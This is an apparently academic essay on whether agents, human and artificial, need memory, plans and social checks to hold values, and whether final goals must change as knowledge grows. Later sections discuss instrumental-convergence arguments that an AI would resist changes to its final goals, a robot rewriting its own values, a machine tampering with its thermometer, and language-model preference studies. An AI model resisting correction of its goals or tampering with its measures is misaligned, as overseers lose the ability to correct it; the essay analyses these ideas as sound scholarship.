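In later essays Haugeland used chess to explain what giving a damn involves. A player who sees that her bishop has moved from a white square to a black one will not accept it. She will check whether somebody knocked the board or whether she misremembered the position. If it kept happening she would have to stop, because she would no longer be playing chess. An ordinary chess program calculates legal moves, but if somebody alters the position in its memory, it calculates from the new position.

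A programmer could add a check for impossible positions, and a rule that shuts the program down if they recur. Haugeland's defenders could answer that these would be the programmer's standards, just as the torpedo's goal was the navy's. But somebody had to teach the human player to care about the rules too. A better answer is that her concern for the rules is connected with much else in her life, while the added check is connected with nothing outside the game. She would be embarrassed to find she had cheated by accident, and she might let an illegal move pass if her opponent was six years old. On this view, a stable preference becomes caring through its connections with how the agent notices, feels and chooses in other situations, and a machine could have more or fewer of these connections.

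*Huckleberry Finn* is a problem for the idea that we have to identify with what we care about. Huck has helped Jim escape from slavery and believes, like everyone around him, that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out to turn Jim in but lies to protect him, then despises himself for being weak. Huck doesn't endorse the concern that moves him, but it would be very odd to deny that he cares about Jim. Unlike the smoker's craving, his concern responds to what Jim is like and how Jim has treated him. People can therefore value something without approving of themselves for valuing it.

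### Plans and temptation

Even someone who cares steadily about something may briefly act against it. The philosopher Michael Bratman imagines a pianist who performs at a club every night. Each morning he wants to play well that night more than he wants wine at dinner, but when a friend offers him a good bottle each evening, he wants the wine more. If he drinks it, he plays badly and regrets it afterwards.

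His preference could reverse like this because of *discounting*, the tendency to give rewards less value the longer one has to wait for them. For many people, the value of a reward falls steeply over the first part of the delay and more gently after that. A common formula for this pattern is

V = A / (1 + kt)

where *A* is what the reward will be worth when it comes, *t* is the time until then, and *k* measures how strongly the person discounts. Let the wine be worth 6 and a good performance 10, with *k* equal to 1 per hour. Dinner is at 7 p.m. and the performance at 9 p.m.

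| Time | Value of the wine | Value of playing well |
|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | 6/9 = 0.67 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| 5 p.m. | 6/3 = 2 | 10/5 = 2 |
| 7 p.m. | 6/1 = 6 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

He prefers playing well until five o'clock and the wine after that, although he has learned nothing new about either. If every hour of delay reduced a reward's value by the same 10 per cent, playing well would be worth 10 × 0.9², or 8.1, at dinner. That is more than the wine's 6, so his preference for playing well would last all day.

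Bratman's remedy is a plan, because he thinks an intention settles a question in a way that even a strong desire does not (*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, 1987). Once the pianist has decided to refuse the wine, he can stop weighing the choice and start making arrangements, such as ordering mineral water. He should reopen the decision only if he gets a good reason to. If the club cancels the performance at six, he has one and should enjoy the wine. A stronger desire for wine at seven is not a good reason, because he expected it that morning. Bratman later added that the pianist can look ahead to the end of the evening, when he would regret dropping the plan or be glad he kept it.

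Bratman also used plans to answer Watson's objection. He wanted to explain why some attitudes represent the agent's own point of view and others, such as a craving, don't. The pianist might have a policy of treating his playing as a reason for action, and of not treating wine as one on working nights. That policy can represent his point of view because it connects what he does in the morning, at dinner and next month.

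Someone can have values with very little planning, though. A four-year-old can love her dog without having a policy about it. Galen Strawson, a philosopher who says he has hardly any sense of his life as a continuing story, argues that people like him can still be good and loyal friends. The pianist also still values his music at seven o'clock, but in Watson's terms, he then wants the wine more strongly than he values playing well. He needs a plan to act on that value at dinner, but he can have the value without one. Still, if he drank the wine every night for ten years, we would start to doubt that playing well meant much to him.

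### People who cannot remember their past

If valuing requires an agent to connect its past with its future, people with severe amnesia should find it difficult to value things. The best test of this is the case of K.C., a man who had a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was about thirty. The accident destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus, a structure on each side of the brain needed to form and recall memories.

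K.C. lost his *episodic memory*, the ability to recall events from his own life as he had experienced them. He still knew facts about himself, such as that he had finished high school and that his brother had died. He couldn't imagine his future either. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing tomorrow, he said his mind was blank, and compared trying to imagine it to looking for a chair in an empty room.

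Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, argue against many writers' description of people like K.C. as stuck in the present. They offered K.C. choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. If he were trapped in the present, he should discount the future far more steeply than other people do, and if time meant nothing to him, he should always take the larger sum. Instead, he waited for a later reward only if it was big enough, and his discounting was within the normal range for delays of up to ten years, as Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) had first reported in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*. Other people with amnesia don't discount unusually steeply either. Kwan, Craver and colleagues, in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, take this as a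 sign that people can value future rewards without being able to imagine their own future in detail.

*The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* (Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues, 2021) compared 41 healthy people with 12 patients who had damage to the region that Elliot lost, and found that the patients discounted later rewards more steeply. Both groups became more willing to wait when they imagined particular events in their own future. So picturing the future can help people be patient, although K.C. was patient without being able to do it.

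People with hippocampal damage also do badly on the Iowa gambling task, apparently because they never learn which decks are good rather than because they don't care about consequences. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that they favour no deck, whereas ventromedial patients tend to prefer the risky, high-paying ones. The hippocampal patients even sweated before choosing. In *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues likewise found no recklessness in a person with episodic amnesia.

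Choosing between sums of money reveals preferences, which K.C. could have without valuing anything. Craver and colleagues have some evidence about more than his preferences. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, K.C. scored in the lowest one per cent for living for the pleasure of the moment and was strongly oriented towards the future. He knew that people who regret something are angry with themselves and try to make it right. But he couldn't name a regret of his own, and he didn't think Richard Nixon had any.

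His choices also showed the *Allais effect*, in which people pass up a better gamble for a sure gain but change their preference when neither option is certain. They may do this because they expect to regret losing a sure thing, or they may just like certainty. A workshop abstract from Washington University on work by Craver and Rosenbaum mentions evidence that people with episodic amnesia feel pride, shame and regret.

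K.C. had been a thrill-seeker before his accident and became quiet and reserved after it. He described himself accurately as he was after the accident, so he must have learned something about himself without remembering the experiences that taught him. He therefore can't have been relying only on values he had formed before the accident. Another patient, H.C., has had poor episodic memory since early childhood, and her choices about the future were like other people's too.

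Memory may still affect how people apply their values. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, patients with hippocampal damage were less willing than healthy people to approve of directly harming someone for a greater good. However, *Episodic processes in moral decisions* (Hunsberger, Keane and Verfaellie, 2021) describes the findings on amnesia and moral judgement as inconsistent.

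It also makes some values hard to live by. K.C. could think it important to keep promises and still break one he had made the day before, because he didn't know he had made it. Becoming attached to new people seems difficult too. *Memory as Social Glue*, a study of amnesic patients' relationships, describes K.C. as polite and friendly, but he made few close friends in the decades after his accident. H.C., however, became engaged.

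An agent does have to retain something to keep a value, but it doesn't have to remember any event. In the 1990s, Daniel Tranel and Damasio arranged for one person to treat a severely amnesic patient kindly and another to treat him unpleasantly. He could not remember meeting either. When the researchers later showed him photographs and asked whom he would go to for help, he tended to choose the kind person.

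### Correction by other people

K.C. can use a notebook to remember what he promised, but not to check whether he still understands promises as he used to. A person living alone could have the same difficulty, even with an excellent memory.

Suppose a hermit vows as a young man to spare all animals. For twenty years he leaves the deer and hares in peace. Then rats get into his grain, and he kills them. He doesn't think he has broken his vow, because it seems to him that the vow was never about vermin. Either he now values animals less, or he is mistaken about what his old value requires.

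Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) makes such cases seem impossible to settle for someone on his own. Kripke imagines a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her sums fit addition, but they also fit a rule he calls "quus", which gives the same answers for those numbers and 5 for all others. Nothing in her past sums shows which rule she was following. The hermit's record similarly fits both "spare all animals" and "spare all animals except rats", since he had never met a rat. Ludwig Wittgenstein had worried that if whatever seems right to a person is right, the word "right" has no meaning. On Kripke's reading, the word gets its meaning from other people, who count someone as following a rule when his answers agree with theirs.

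However, the hermit has more evidence than his record, and he can weigh it alone. He may recall that he made the vow after finding a fox in a trap, because he couldn't bear its pain. If he still can't bear the thought of a fox in pain, and he realises that rats feel pain as foxes do, he has good reason to think he misapplied his value. If a fox's pain no longer troubles him either, the value itself has probably changed.

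His method is unreliable in one respect, because whatever changed his judgement about rats may also have changed his memories and his other values. If they all changed together, they would still agree with one another, and he might notice nothing wrong. Old friends whose values had not changed with his might be shocked by the dead rats.

How much friends can help depends on how independently they judge. If each of three friends has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about what the vow requires, and their errors are unconnected, the majority will be wrong with a probability of

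3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3 per cent of the time. If all three took their opinion from the same preacher, they will be wrong together, and the majority will be wrong 10 per cent of the time, like any one of them.

Huck's neighbours were all wrong about Jim. They would have told Huck that he was making a mistake, and he would have been a worse person if he had listened. Critics of Kripke, including Simon Blackburn, pointed out that a community, like an individual, has only a limited record of past judgements, so a whole village could drift away from its old values without noticing. Agreement with one's neighbours can therefore be good evidence that a value has been applied correctly, but it doesn't make the application correct.

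So a solitary agent could have values, and could sometimes tell a changed value from a misapplied one, if it had reasons for the value and other concerns to check it against. It would miss some changes that other people would catch. A human hermit has already had a good deal of help from other people, who raised him and taught him the language in which he made his vow.

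## Whether values must change as knowledge grows

The hermit knew only deer and hares until rats got into his grain, and then he had to decide whether his vow covered rats too. People who keep learning often face such questions, and learning can affect their values in at least four ways.

As people learn more, they may change what they do without changing what they value. In the 1970s many parents laid their babies face down to sleep because doctors recommended it. Researchers later linked that position to cot death, and parents began laying babies on their backs. Their goal of keeping their babies alive had not changed.

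As agents learn more, they may change how they describe what they value. Suppose a warden has spent years protecting a rare butterfly on one hillside, and a geneticist tells him that the butterflies there belong to two species that look alike, one of them common. He still wants to protect the rare butterfly, but he has to work out which butterflies those are and whether he cares about the others.

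People who learn something new may discover that two of their values conflict. A son wants his elderly father to be safe and also to keep living independently. These wishes never conflicted until an optician found that the father, who lives miles from any shop, could no longer see well enough to drive.

People may also adopt or lose a final end. A woman who signs up for an astronomy class because it fits her timetable may end up caring about the stars for their own sake. A young officer in the 1820s who would have died for his honour might go to the funeral of a friend killed in a duel, argue about it for years, and eventually no longer see why an insult should matter so much.

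Everyone in this debate can agree that learning should change an agent's choice of means. Even Bostrom, who thinks intelligent agents will usually resist changes to their final goals, expects them to revise their subgoals routinely. The dispute is about final goals. One complication is that when someone redescribes what she values, it isn't always clear whether she still has the same value.

### Values that refer to things that don't exist

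Suppose a widow prays every night that her husband's soul is at peace, and then stops believing in souls. She still loves him, but her wish is now about something she thinks doesn't exist. She faces an *ontological crisis*, which happens when an agent's improved picture of the world no longer contains the things its values refer to.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines this problem in machines. In one example, a machine that has learned classical physics aims to keep part of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. If the machine adopts quantum physics, its goal may no longer determine which states of the world it should prefer.

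A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the machine's goal in terms of its sensory input, such as a thermometer reading, since this doesn't change when the machine's theory does. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. A reading is only a stand-in for the temperature, and the machine might tamper with the thermometer instead of warming the room.

He proposes translating values from the old model to the new one. The method matches each new state to one or more old states, with numbers that add up to 1, and gives the new state the average value of its matches:

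U<sub>new</sub>(s) = Σ P(o | s) × U<sub>old</sub>(o)

Here *s* is the new state, *o* stands for each old state in turn, P(o | s) is how strongly *s* matches *o*, and U<sub>old</sub>(o) is what the old state was worth.

Suppose a collector divides paintings into genuine Rembrandts, worth 10 to her, and copies, worth 0. She then learns that some paintings came from his workshop, where he painted the faces and his pupils painted the clothes. If the method matches a workshop painting to a Rembrandt with weight 0.7 and to a copy with weight 0.3, the painting's value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

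De Blanc gets the matching numbers from how the two models behave. He looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction between the new model and the old. The translations are good if the agent can predict what an action will do in one model by translating its situation into the other, predicting the result there, and translating that back. Both models should also lead the agent to expect the same sensations. A program searches for these translations by starting with random numbers and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the total error.

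De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. Most people would say it should still go to the right end, though de Blanc allows that someone might, less naturally, choose the square just before it.

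The program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It matched the new middle square about half to each of the old corridor's two inner squares. The right end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other square had a value of 0, as most people would expect.

The answer is less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. If that square was worth 10 and the others nothing, the new middle square would be worth about 5. The agent's old goal doesn't determine whether standing there really is half as good.

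The collector's 7 has the same weakness. It is the expected value of a painting with a 70 per cent chance of being a Rembrandt, but she knows this one came from the workshop. If she loved the faces, she might value it at 9, and if she loved owning something that only Rembrandt had touched, she might value it at 1. She has to decide what she cared about, and she can't do that by comparing the two models.

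The angler who came to believe that fish feel pain raises a more serious problem. His old and new pictures of the world both predict that a hooked fish will wriggle. If he matched the two pictures by the behaviour they predict, he would pair the suffering fish with the unfeeling fish he used to believe in, and he would go on giving its pain no weight. His discovery mattered because it changed what he thought the wriggling was, though it changed almost none of his predictions.

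De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and doesn't claim that it solves the general problem. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and large models would need too much computation. The agent's senses and ways of acting must also stay the same. He also suggests studying how people get through such crises. If the widow began tending her husband's garden, it would be hard to say whether this was a new form of her old wish or a different wish that had replaced it.

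### Arguments that final ends answer to knowledge

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the American philosopher John Dewey argued that we cannot judge an end separately from the means of reaching it. He thought means and ends form a continuum, because whatever we achieve becomes a condition of what happens next. He illustrated this with a comic essay by Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They enjoy the pork so much that they build houses and burn them down to get more.

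Dewey observed that burning down houses to get roast pork would not be absurd if an end had a value independent of what is lost in reaching it. We think it absurd because we judge the pork together with the loss of the house. But that loss counts against the pork only for people who also want somewhere to live. Someone who cared only about pork, and had an endless supply of houses, would have no reason to stop. Dewey could fairly answer that nobody is like that, and that people learn what their ends are worth by living with the results.

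In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed that we go back and forth between our principles and our particular judgements, revising either until they agree, a state he called *reflective equilibrium*. Suppose a teacher believes that marks should depend only on the work a student hands in, but also feels sure that it would be unfair to fail a girl whose father died during the exams. She can change her principle, perhaps by allowing a second attempt, or decide that her feeling about the girl was only pity. Rawls thought some judgements, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, deserve more confidence than others, but he treated none as permanently fixed.

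His method gives people a reason to look for conflicts they haven't noticed, and to take account of anything they learn, including where their values came from. But two people who start with different convictions could each reach an equilibrium and still disagree, and a fanatic whose convictions already fit together might have nothing to change.

Peter Railton proposed a different standard, which is what a better-informed version of a person would want for that person. In "Moral Realism" (1986), he imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew all about his condition would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton adds that Lonnie could learn this without any theory if he happened to drink something clear, felt better, and began to want it the next time he was ill.

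The milk is a means to feeling better, but Railton applied the same standard to things people want for their own sake. An actor might want fame for itself, but if he knew vividly what fame would be like in twenty years, he might wish his present self wanted something else. The philosopher Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that nobody could understand every possible life from a single point of view. To know what a quiet life would be like for someone who enjoys it, the actor might have to lose the restlessness that lets him know what fame would be like for him.

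The informed actor's desires still depend on what kind of person he is. Dewey's villagers and Rawls's teacher likewise revise their ends in light of other things they care about. A contributor to the online discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* thinks that all ethical reasoning works this way and, much like Hume, doubts that it can create new desires. If someone says it is ethical to buy bananas and paint them purple, we ask why, and presumably only an answer that appealed to something we already wanted would move us.

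Agnes Callard thinks people can also work towards values they don't yet have. In *Aspiration* (2018), she discusses students who take a music class because they want to learn to appreciate music. Such a student can't yet hear what is good about a symphony and may have to bribe herself to sit through it. She knows her present reasons are poor and hopes to replace them with better ones. Callard calls the student's present reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate reasons she will understand only later.

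Bostrom considers a similar case, in which a woman who doesn't much like children decides to have one and predicts that she will come to value the child for its own sake. He suggests that she may already want to become a person who cares about somebody in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent. In either case, the new final end serves an old one. Callard would reply that the old wish is too vague to explain the choice, because the woman doesn't yet know what caring about her child will be like and has to find out by doing it.

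Callard's account fits the way people learn to love music, and it resembles Weinbaum and Veitas's account of how goals form. But a cult recruit could say, just as a music student could, that he will see the point later. The student can check her progress against other things she knows, for example by noticing whether she hears details she used to miss, while the recruit may have nothing to check except his growing enthusiasm. Callard also argues that acquiring a value, such as a love of symphonies, can be rational, which doesn't mean that anyone has to acquire it.

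### Why an agent might protect its ends

Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters it to enjoy burning them. The altered agent would destroy the books it once collected, so the original agent has a strong reason to prevent the alteration. Bostrom argues more generally that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to protect them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes *goal preservation*, an agent's resistance to changes in its final goals, as one of the goals that writers commonly expect almost any rational agent to share.

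The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the well-known example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill some of them after taking it. Telling him that he would enjoy the killing, or be glad afterwards that he took the pill, wouldn't persuade him.

In 1928 the real Gandhi had a doctor kill a calf at his ashram by injection because it was dying in great pain. Many Hindus were outraged, but he argued that non-violence itself required it. The facts about the calf gave him a reason that he could judge by a concern he already had, whereas the pill would have changed what he wanted without giving him any reason to want it. So although he is surely right to refuse the pill, that doesn't show that he should refuse to learn things that might change his mind.

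Bostrom also lists situations in which an agent might change its final goals deliberately:

- Other people may refuse to deal with an agent that they expect to break its word. It could then gain by making the honouring of agreements one of its final goals, which is also the exception that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives.
- Other people may care what its goals are, and it may want to please them or to frustrate them.
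- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate.
- Part of a complicated set of goals may cost more to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

In each case the agent gives up or adds a goal to serve something else it wants. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) holds that an argument for survival has to take account of the agent's other goals, and the same is true of an argument for keeping any one goal. For example, a man who loves both gambling and his family might serve his values as a whole better by taking a pill that ended his love of gambling.

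Frankfurt described a kind of resistance that doesn't depend on calculating consequences. In "Rationality and the Unthinkable" (1988), he discussed actions a person can't bring himself to perform, even if he thinks there are good reasons for them. In a later essay, he imagined a mother who decides that it would be best to give up her child for adoption but finds, when the moment comes, that she can't do it. Unlike the reluctant smoker, who also can't do what he thinks best but wishes he could, the mother doesn't want to be able to give up her child, and she would object to a treatment that made it easy.

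Frankfurt thought people need limits of this kind. If someone could bring himself to do anything, given the right inducement, it would be hard to say what he stood for. This seems true, but what a person finds unthinkable may depend on prejudice or ignorance. A snob might find it unthinkable to eat at the same table as his gardener. He could learn a good deal by doing it, and he would be wrong to protect his reluctance just because it felt like part of him.

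### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that reason doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Means-rationality is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as instrumental rationality. Omohundro and Bostrom can appeal only to means-rationality, since they want their argument to apply to agents with almost any goals.

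In one of the paper's examples, a woman called Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines cake from a friend. Nobody had offered her cake on Monday while she still had the goal, and by Tuesday she no longer had it. Southan and his colleagues conclude that she never neglected the means to a goal she had at the time.

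A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* responds by simplifying another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is refusing to do something necessary for that. Similarly, a driver who sets out across a desert with an empty fuel can is foolish when he leaves, whatever happens later.

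Southan and his colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will lack the means to one's end. But they make an exception when the missing means is having the goal itself, because Marian will no longer have the goal when she fails to achieve it.

The exception seems right for some wants and wrong for others. Derek Parfit pointed out that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. If you want to go swimming tomorrow but wake up with no wish to swim, you lose nothing by staying at home. Ronya's wish for cake is probably like this. But Marian may want the wall to be blue because her sister is moving in on Wednesday and hates the present colour. Marian knows on the first day that her sister will hate it just as much even if Marian loses interest. Gandhi's concern for other people's lives is also unconditional, because people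 who are killed lose their lives whether or not he still cares about them.

Southan would say that Gandhi may have a moral reason to refuse the pill, but that Bostrom's argument can't rely on moral reasons. He also claims less than his critics sometimes suppose. In the online discussion, he accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and he doesn't predict that machines will abandon their goals. He finds it plausible that people will build machines with self-protecting preferences, but he says an argument that relies on this no longer applies to every likely superintelligence.

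Whether a machine would protect its goals depends on how it judges the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for situations in which the argument fails. They concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current goals.

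Suppose a robot values books and can save 10 a year for the next three years. It could also immediately rewrite itself to value specks of dust, 100 of which will settle on it every year with no effort on its part.

| How the robot judges its future | Value of keeping its love of books | Value of coming to love dust |
|---|---|---|
| By its present values, knowing that it would stop saving books | 30 | 0 |
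| By its present values, wrongly expecting to go on saving books | 30 | 30 |
| By whatever values it will have at the time | 30 | 300 |

A robot has a reason to refuse a change to its values only if it foresees the change and judges it by its present values. A robot that judged by its future values would immediately rewrite itself to want whatever was easiest to get, which would not be a response to knowledge.

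### Whether a machine would question its own goal

Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a machine with a general understanding of the world might well change its final goal. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it can choose how to reach a destination. Totschnig thinks full autonomy would include choosing one's own goals, and he sees no reason a machine couldn't have it.

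He argues first that the meaning of a goal depends on the agent's understanding of the world. If people today received instructions about phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, they would have to choose between what the writers meant and what the writers would have meant if they had known modern chemistry. Courts face a similar choice when they interpret an old constitution. Even the goal of making paperclips eventually becomes unclear, because a machine that had used up all the paper and all the people who might use paperclips would have to decide whether its products were still paperclips.

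This is de Blanc's problem, but Totschnig doubts that a designer could settle the translation in advance. Humans have held many different worldviews, and a superhuman machine's might be stranger than any of them. He concludes that a machine that interprets its goal is, for all practical purposes, choosing it. That slightly overstates the machine's freedom. A judge has some freedom in interpreting a constitution, but she can't read a ban on torture as permission to torture. The machine might likewise arrive at a surprising idea of what a paperclip is and still care about nothing but paperclips.

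Totschnig also argues that a machine with general intelligence would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has force only because it serves some value, and it would ignore a goal that served none. But not every goal can serve a further value. If the machine makes paperclips for the sake of order, then order is its final goal, and we can ask whether it would ever give that up. In a commentary, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), Dennis summarises Totschnig as holding that a system's values control how its goals change. If that summary is right, Totschnig's argument explains how goals could change but not what would change the values.

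He also argues that a general AI would revise its original goal whether value comes from the objective world or from the machine's own reason, evolution or will. This seems especially doubtful if values come from the machine's will, because it could then simply will the goal it already has.

The Ethics Blog (2022) makes a different criticism of Totschnig, who accuses other writers of imagining future machines as enlarged versions of today's specialised ones. It suggests that he in turn projects humans' ideas about themselves onto AI. This is a fair warning, since a machine need not have the conflicting concerns that usually lead people to reconsider their goals. But it also applies to those who expect a machine to guard its goal as Gandhi would guard his.

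### Reason, survival and the likely effects of learning

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "must". "Values must change as knowledge grows" could mean that rationality requires the change, that the agent won't survive without it, or that learning is likely to cause it. For example, a whaling captain might learn that whales suffer when his crew harpoons them, and that hardly any are left.

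It would be irrational for the whaler to continue if he already cares about cruelty and nothing he cares about more depends on whaling. If the facts don't bear on anything he cares about, Dewey, Rawls and Railton give him no clear reason to change. They show that learning more can give an agent reason to revise its final ends if it has several concerns and can revise one in light of another, as people can. An agent with one simple end that it fully understands might learn everything there is to know and still have no reason to revise that end.

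The captain can survive with less change than that. If the whales run out, he needs another way to earn a living, but he could fish for cod and still wish he were hunting whales. An agent usually has to change its final ends to survive only if those ends endanger it, as a passion for climbing without ropes might.

It is harder to say how learning is likely to affect him. He might spend a summer taking biologists out to count the whales and come to love the animals, naturally, from watching them closely, without any argument compelling him to. Whether other agents would change this way depends on how they are made. In de Blanc's corridor, the agent's goal is separate from its model, so learning changes the goal only through the translation. In people, the experiences that teach us about a thing can also make us care about it. Gallow's Sia, by contrast, tends to keep her desires even though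 they were chosen at random.

A drive to persist could lead an agent to change its values or to keep them, depending on what it is trying to preserve. Suppose a gunman tells Gandhi to take a pill that would make him want to kill, or die. If Gandhi wanted only to keep his body alive, he should take it. But if he thinks of himself as a man who doesn't kill, taking the pill would also be a way of ceasing to exist, so self-preservation gives him no reason to prefer it. Bostrom thinks that for software that can copy itself and swap its memories and skills, keeping the same goals might similarly be a large part of what survival means.

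The Shakers, a Christian community that flourished in nineteenth-century America, practise celibacy. They relied on converts and on children they took in, and their numbers fell from several thousand to a handful. Allowing members to marry and raise their own children might have saved the community, but the Shakers regarded celibacy as part of being a Shaker, so in their eyes a community that gave it up would no longer have been Shaker.

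An agent that wants to keep its character may still change a great deal if it cares only about resembling its recent self. Suppose it replaces 5 per cent of its values each year, chosen at random. It would always closely resemble the agent of the year before, but after forty years it would have kept only about 13 per cent of its original values (0.95<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.13). An agent that wanted to resemble its original self would have to stop the process much earlier.

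One way to keep values from changing is to avoid learning. A man who enjoys meat may refuse to visit a slaughterhouse because he suspects he would become a vegetarian. If he cares only about his dinner, staying away protects what he values. If he also cares about animals, he is protecting his enjoyment of meat by avoiding facts that matter to his concern for them, and he may be behaving worse by his own standards every time he eats meat.

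The values an agent identifies with determine how much it can learn and still be the same agent. If Gandhi had thought of himself as a man who never takes a life, he would have had to become someone else to let the doctor inject the calf. He seems to have thought of himself as someone who tries to spare living things from harm, and he could remain that person while changing his mind about how to do so.

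## What language models show about intelligence, survival and values

Gandhi could change his mind about the calf and still be Gandhi, but a language model, trained on a great deal of human writing, can answer as Gandhi in one conversation and as the gunman in the next. Language models are also a hard case because they are good at finding means to ends and, on some tests, choose consistently between outcomes, yet do nothing to keep a body alive. If they have values, an agent can have values without a drive to persist.

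### Acquired preferences and inherent values

Heylighen says that language models have acquired preferences but no inherent values, partly because they don't keep themselves in existence. A model needs electricity, but data centre staff provide it, and the supply doesn't affect what the model writes. If the power failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore it. He thinks a model can form goals only as means to the goals its users give it. People select AI systems for usefulness, which he thinks makes the systems submissive rather than domineering.

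He also argues that what happens to a model after training doesn't change it, because its developers have frozen the numbers that determine its answers. If it writes that a message made it anxious, that won't affect its answers to the next user, and deleting the conversation removes every trace of the anxiety.

This last argument shows that a model doesn't remember earlier conversations, but K.C. seems to have kept his concern for the future without remembering his past. If training gave a model a tendency to refuse to help poisoners, that tendency is present in every conversation, so in this respect the model may be steadier than most people. But unlike the angler, it can't act differently on Wednesday because of something it learned on Tuesday, unless its developers retrain it or give it notes from earlier conversations.

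The claim that a model's goals come from its users is only partly right. Heylighen himself describes how developers train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. When a model refuses, its behaviour gives avoiding harm priority over the user's goal, which looks a little like judging one's wants by one's values. Heylighen could answer that the developers supplied this priority, but honesty is still a person's own value even though most honest people learned it from their parents.

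A model doesn't produce or maintain itself, but this rules out values only if the constitutive claim is correct, and the case of the immortal mother gives us a reason to doubt it. So Heylighen's argument may show that a model has nothing at stake without showing that it values nothing. To find out whether it has a value system, we have to check whether it ranks the things it favours, applies the ranking across situations and keeps it over time.

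### How consistently models choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models, all from 2024 or earlier. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

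A model's answers to the same question could vary, so the researchers recorded how often it chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The chance of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)]

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1.5, the kayak has 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5. The number in square brackets is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the fall in poverty 84 per cent of the time. If one set of utilities correctly predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to calculate it, the model's preferences fit together.

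The researchers also looked for cycles, such as a model preferring a kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot, and the parrot to the kayak. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models, as measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, were more consistent. They chose more decisively and had fewer cycles in their preferences, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices better. They also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.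 The researchers conclude that language models have developed value systems in a meaningful sense.

### Whether consistent choices amount to a value system

A clerk who always picked the option with the longer description would never produce a cycle, yet he needn't care about anything described. The models' choices were more interesting than his. The utilities of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added spelling mistakes or relabelled the options. But these tests only asked the same question in different ways, and someone who praises honesty in both English and French may still lie to her bank or her children. The open questions come closer to testing whether values apply across situations, and on them even the largest models departed from their utilities in up to four cases in ten.

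When a model had no strong preference, it often chose by position. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome was listed there. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question has no option for it, and point out that the utilities fit much better after averaging over both orders. However, averaging would also improve the fit if the habit were just a bias, because the bias favors each outcome in one of the two orders and so cancels out.

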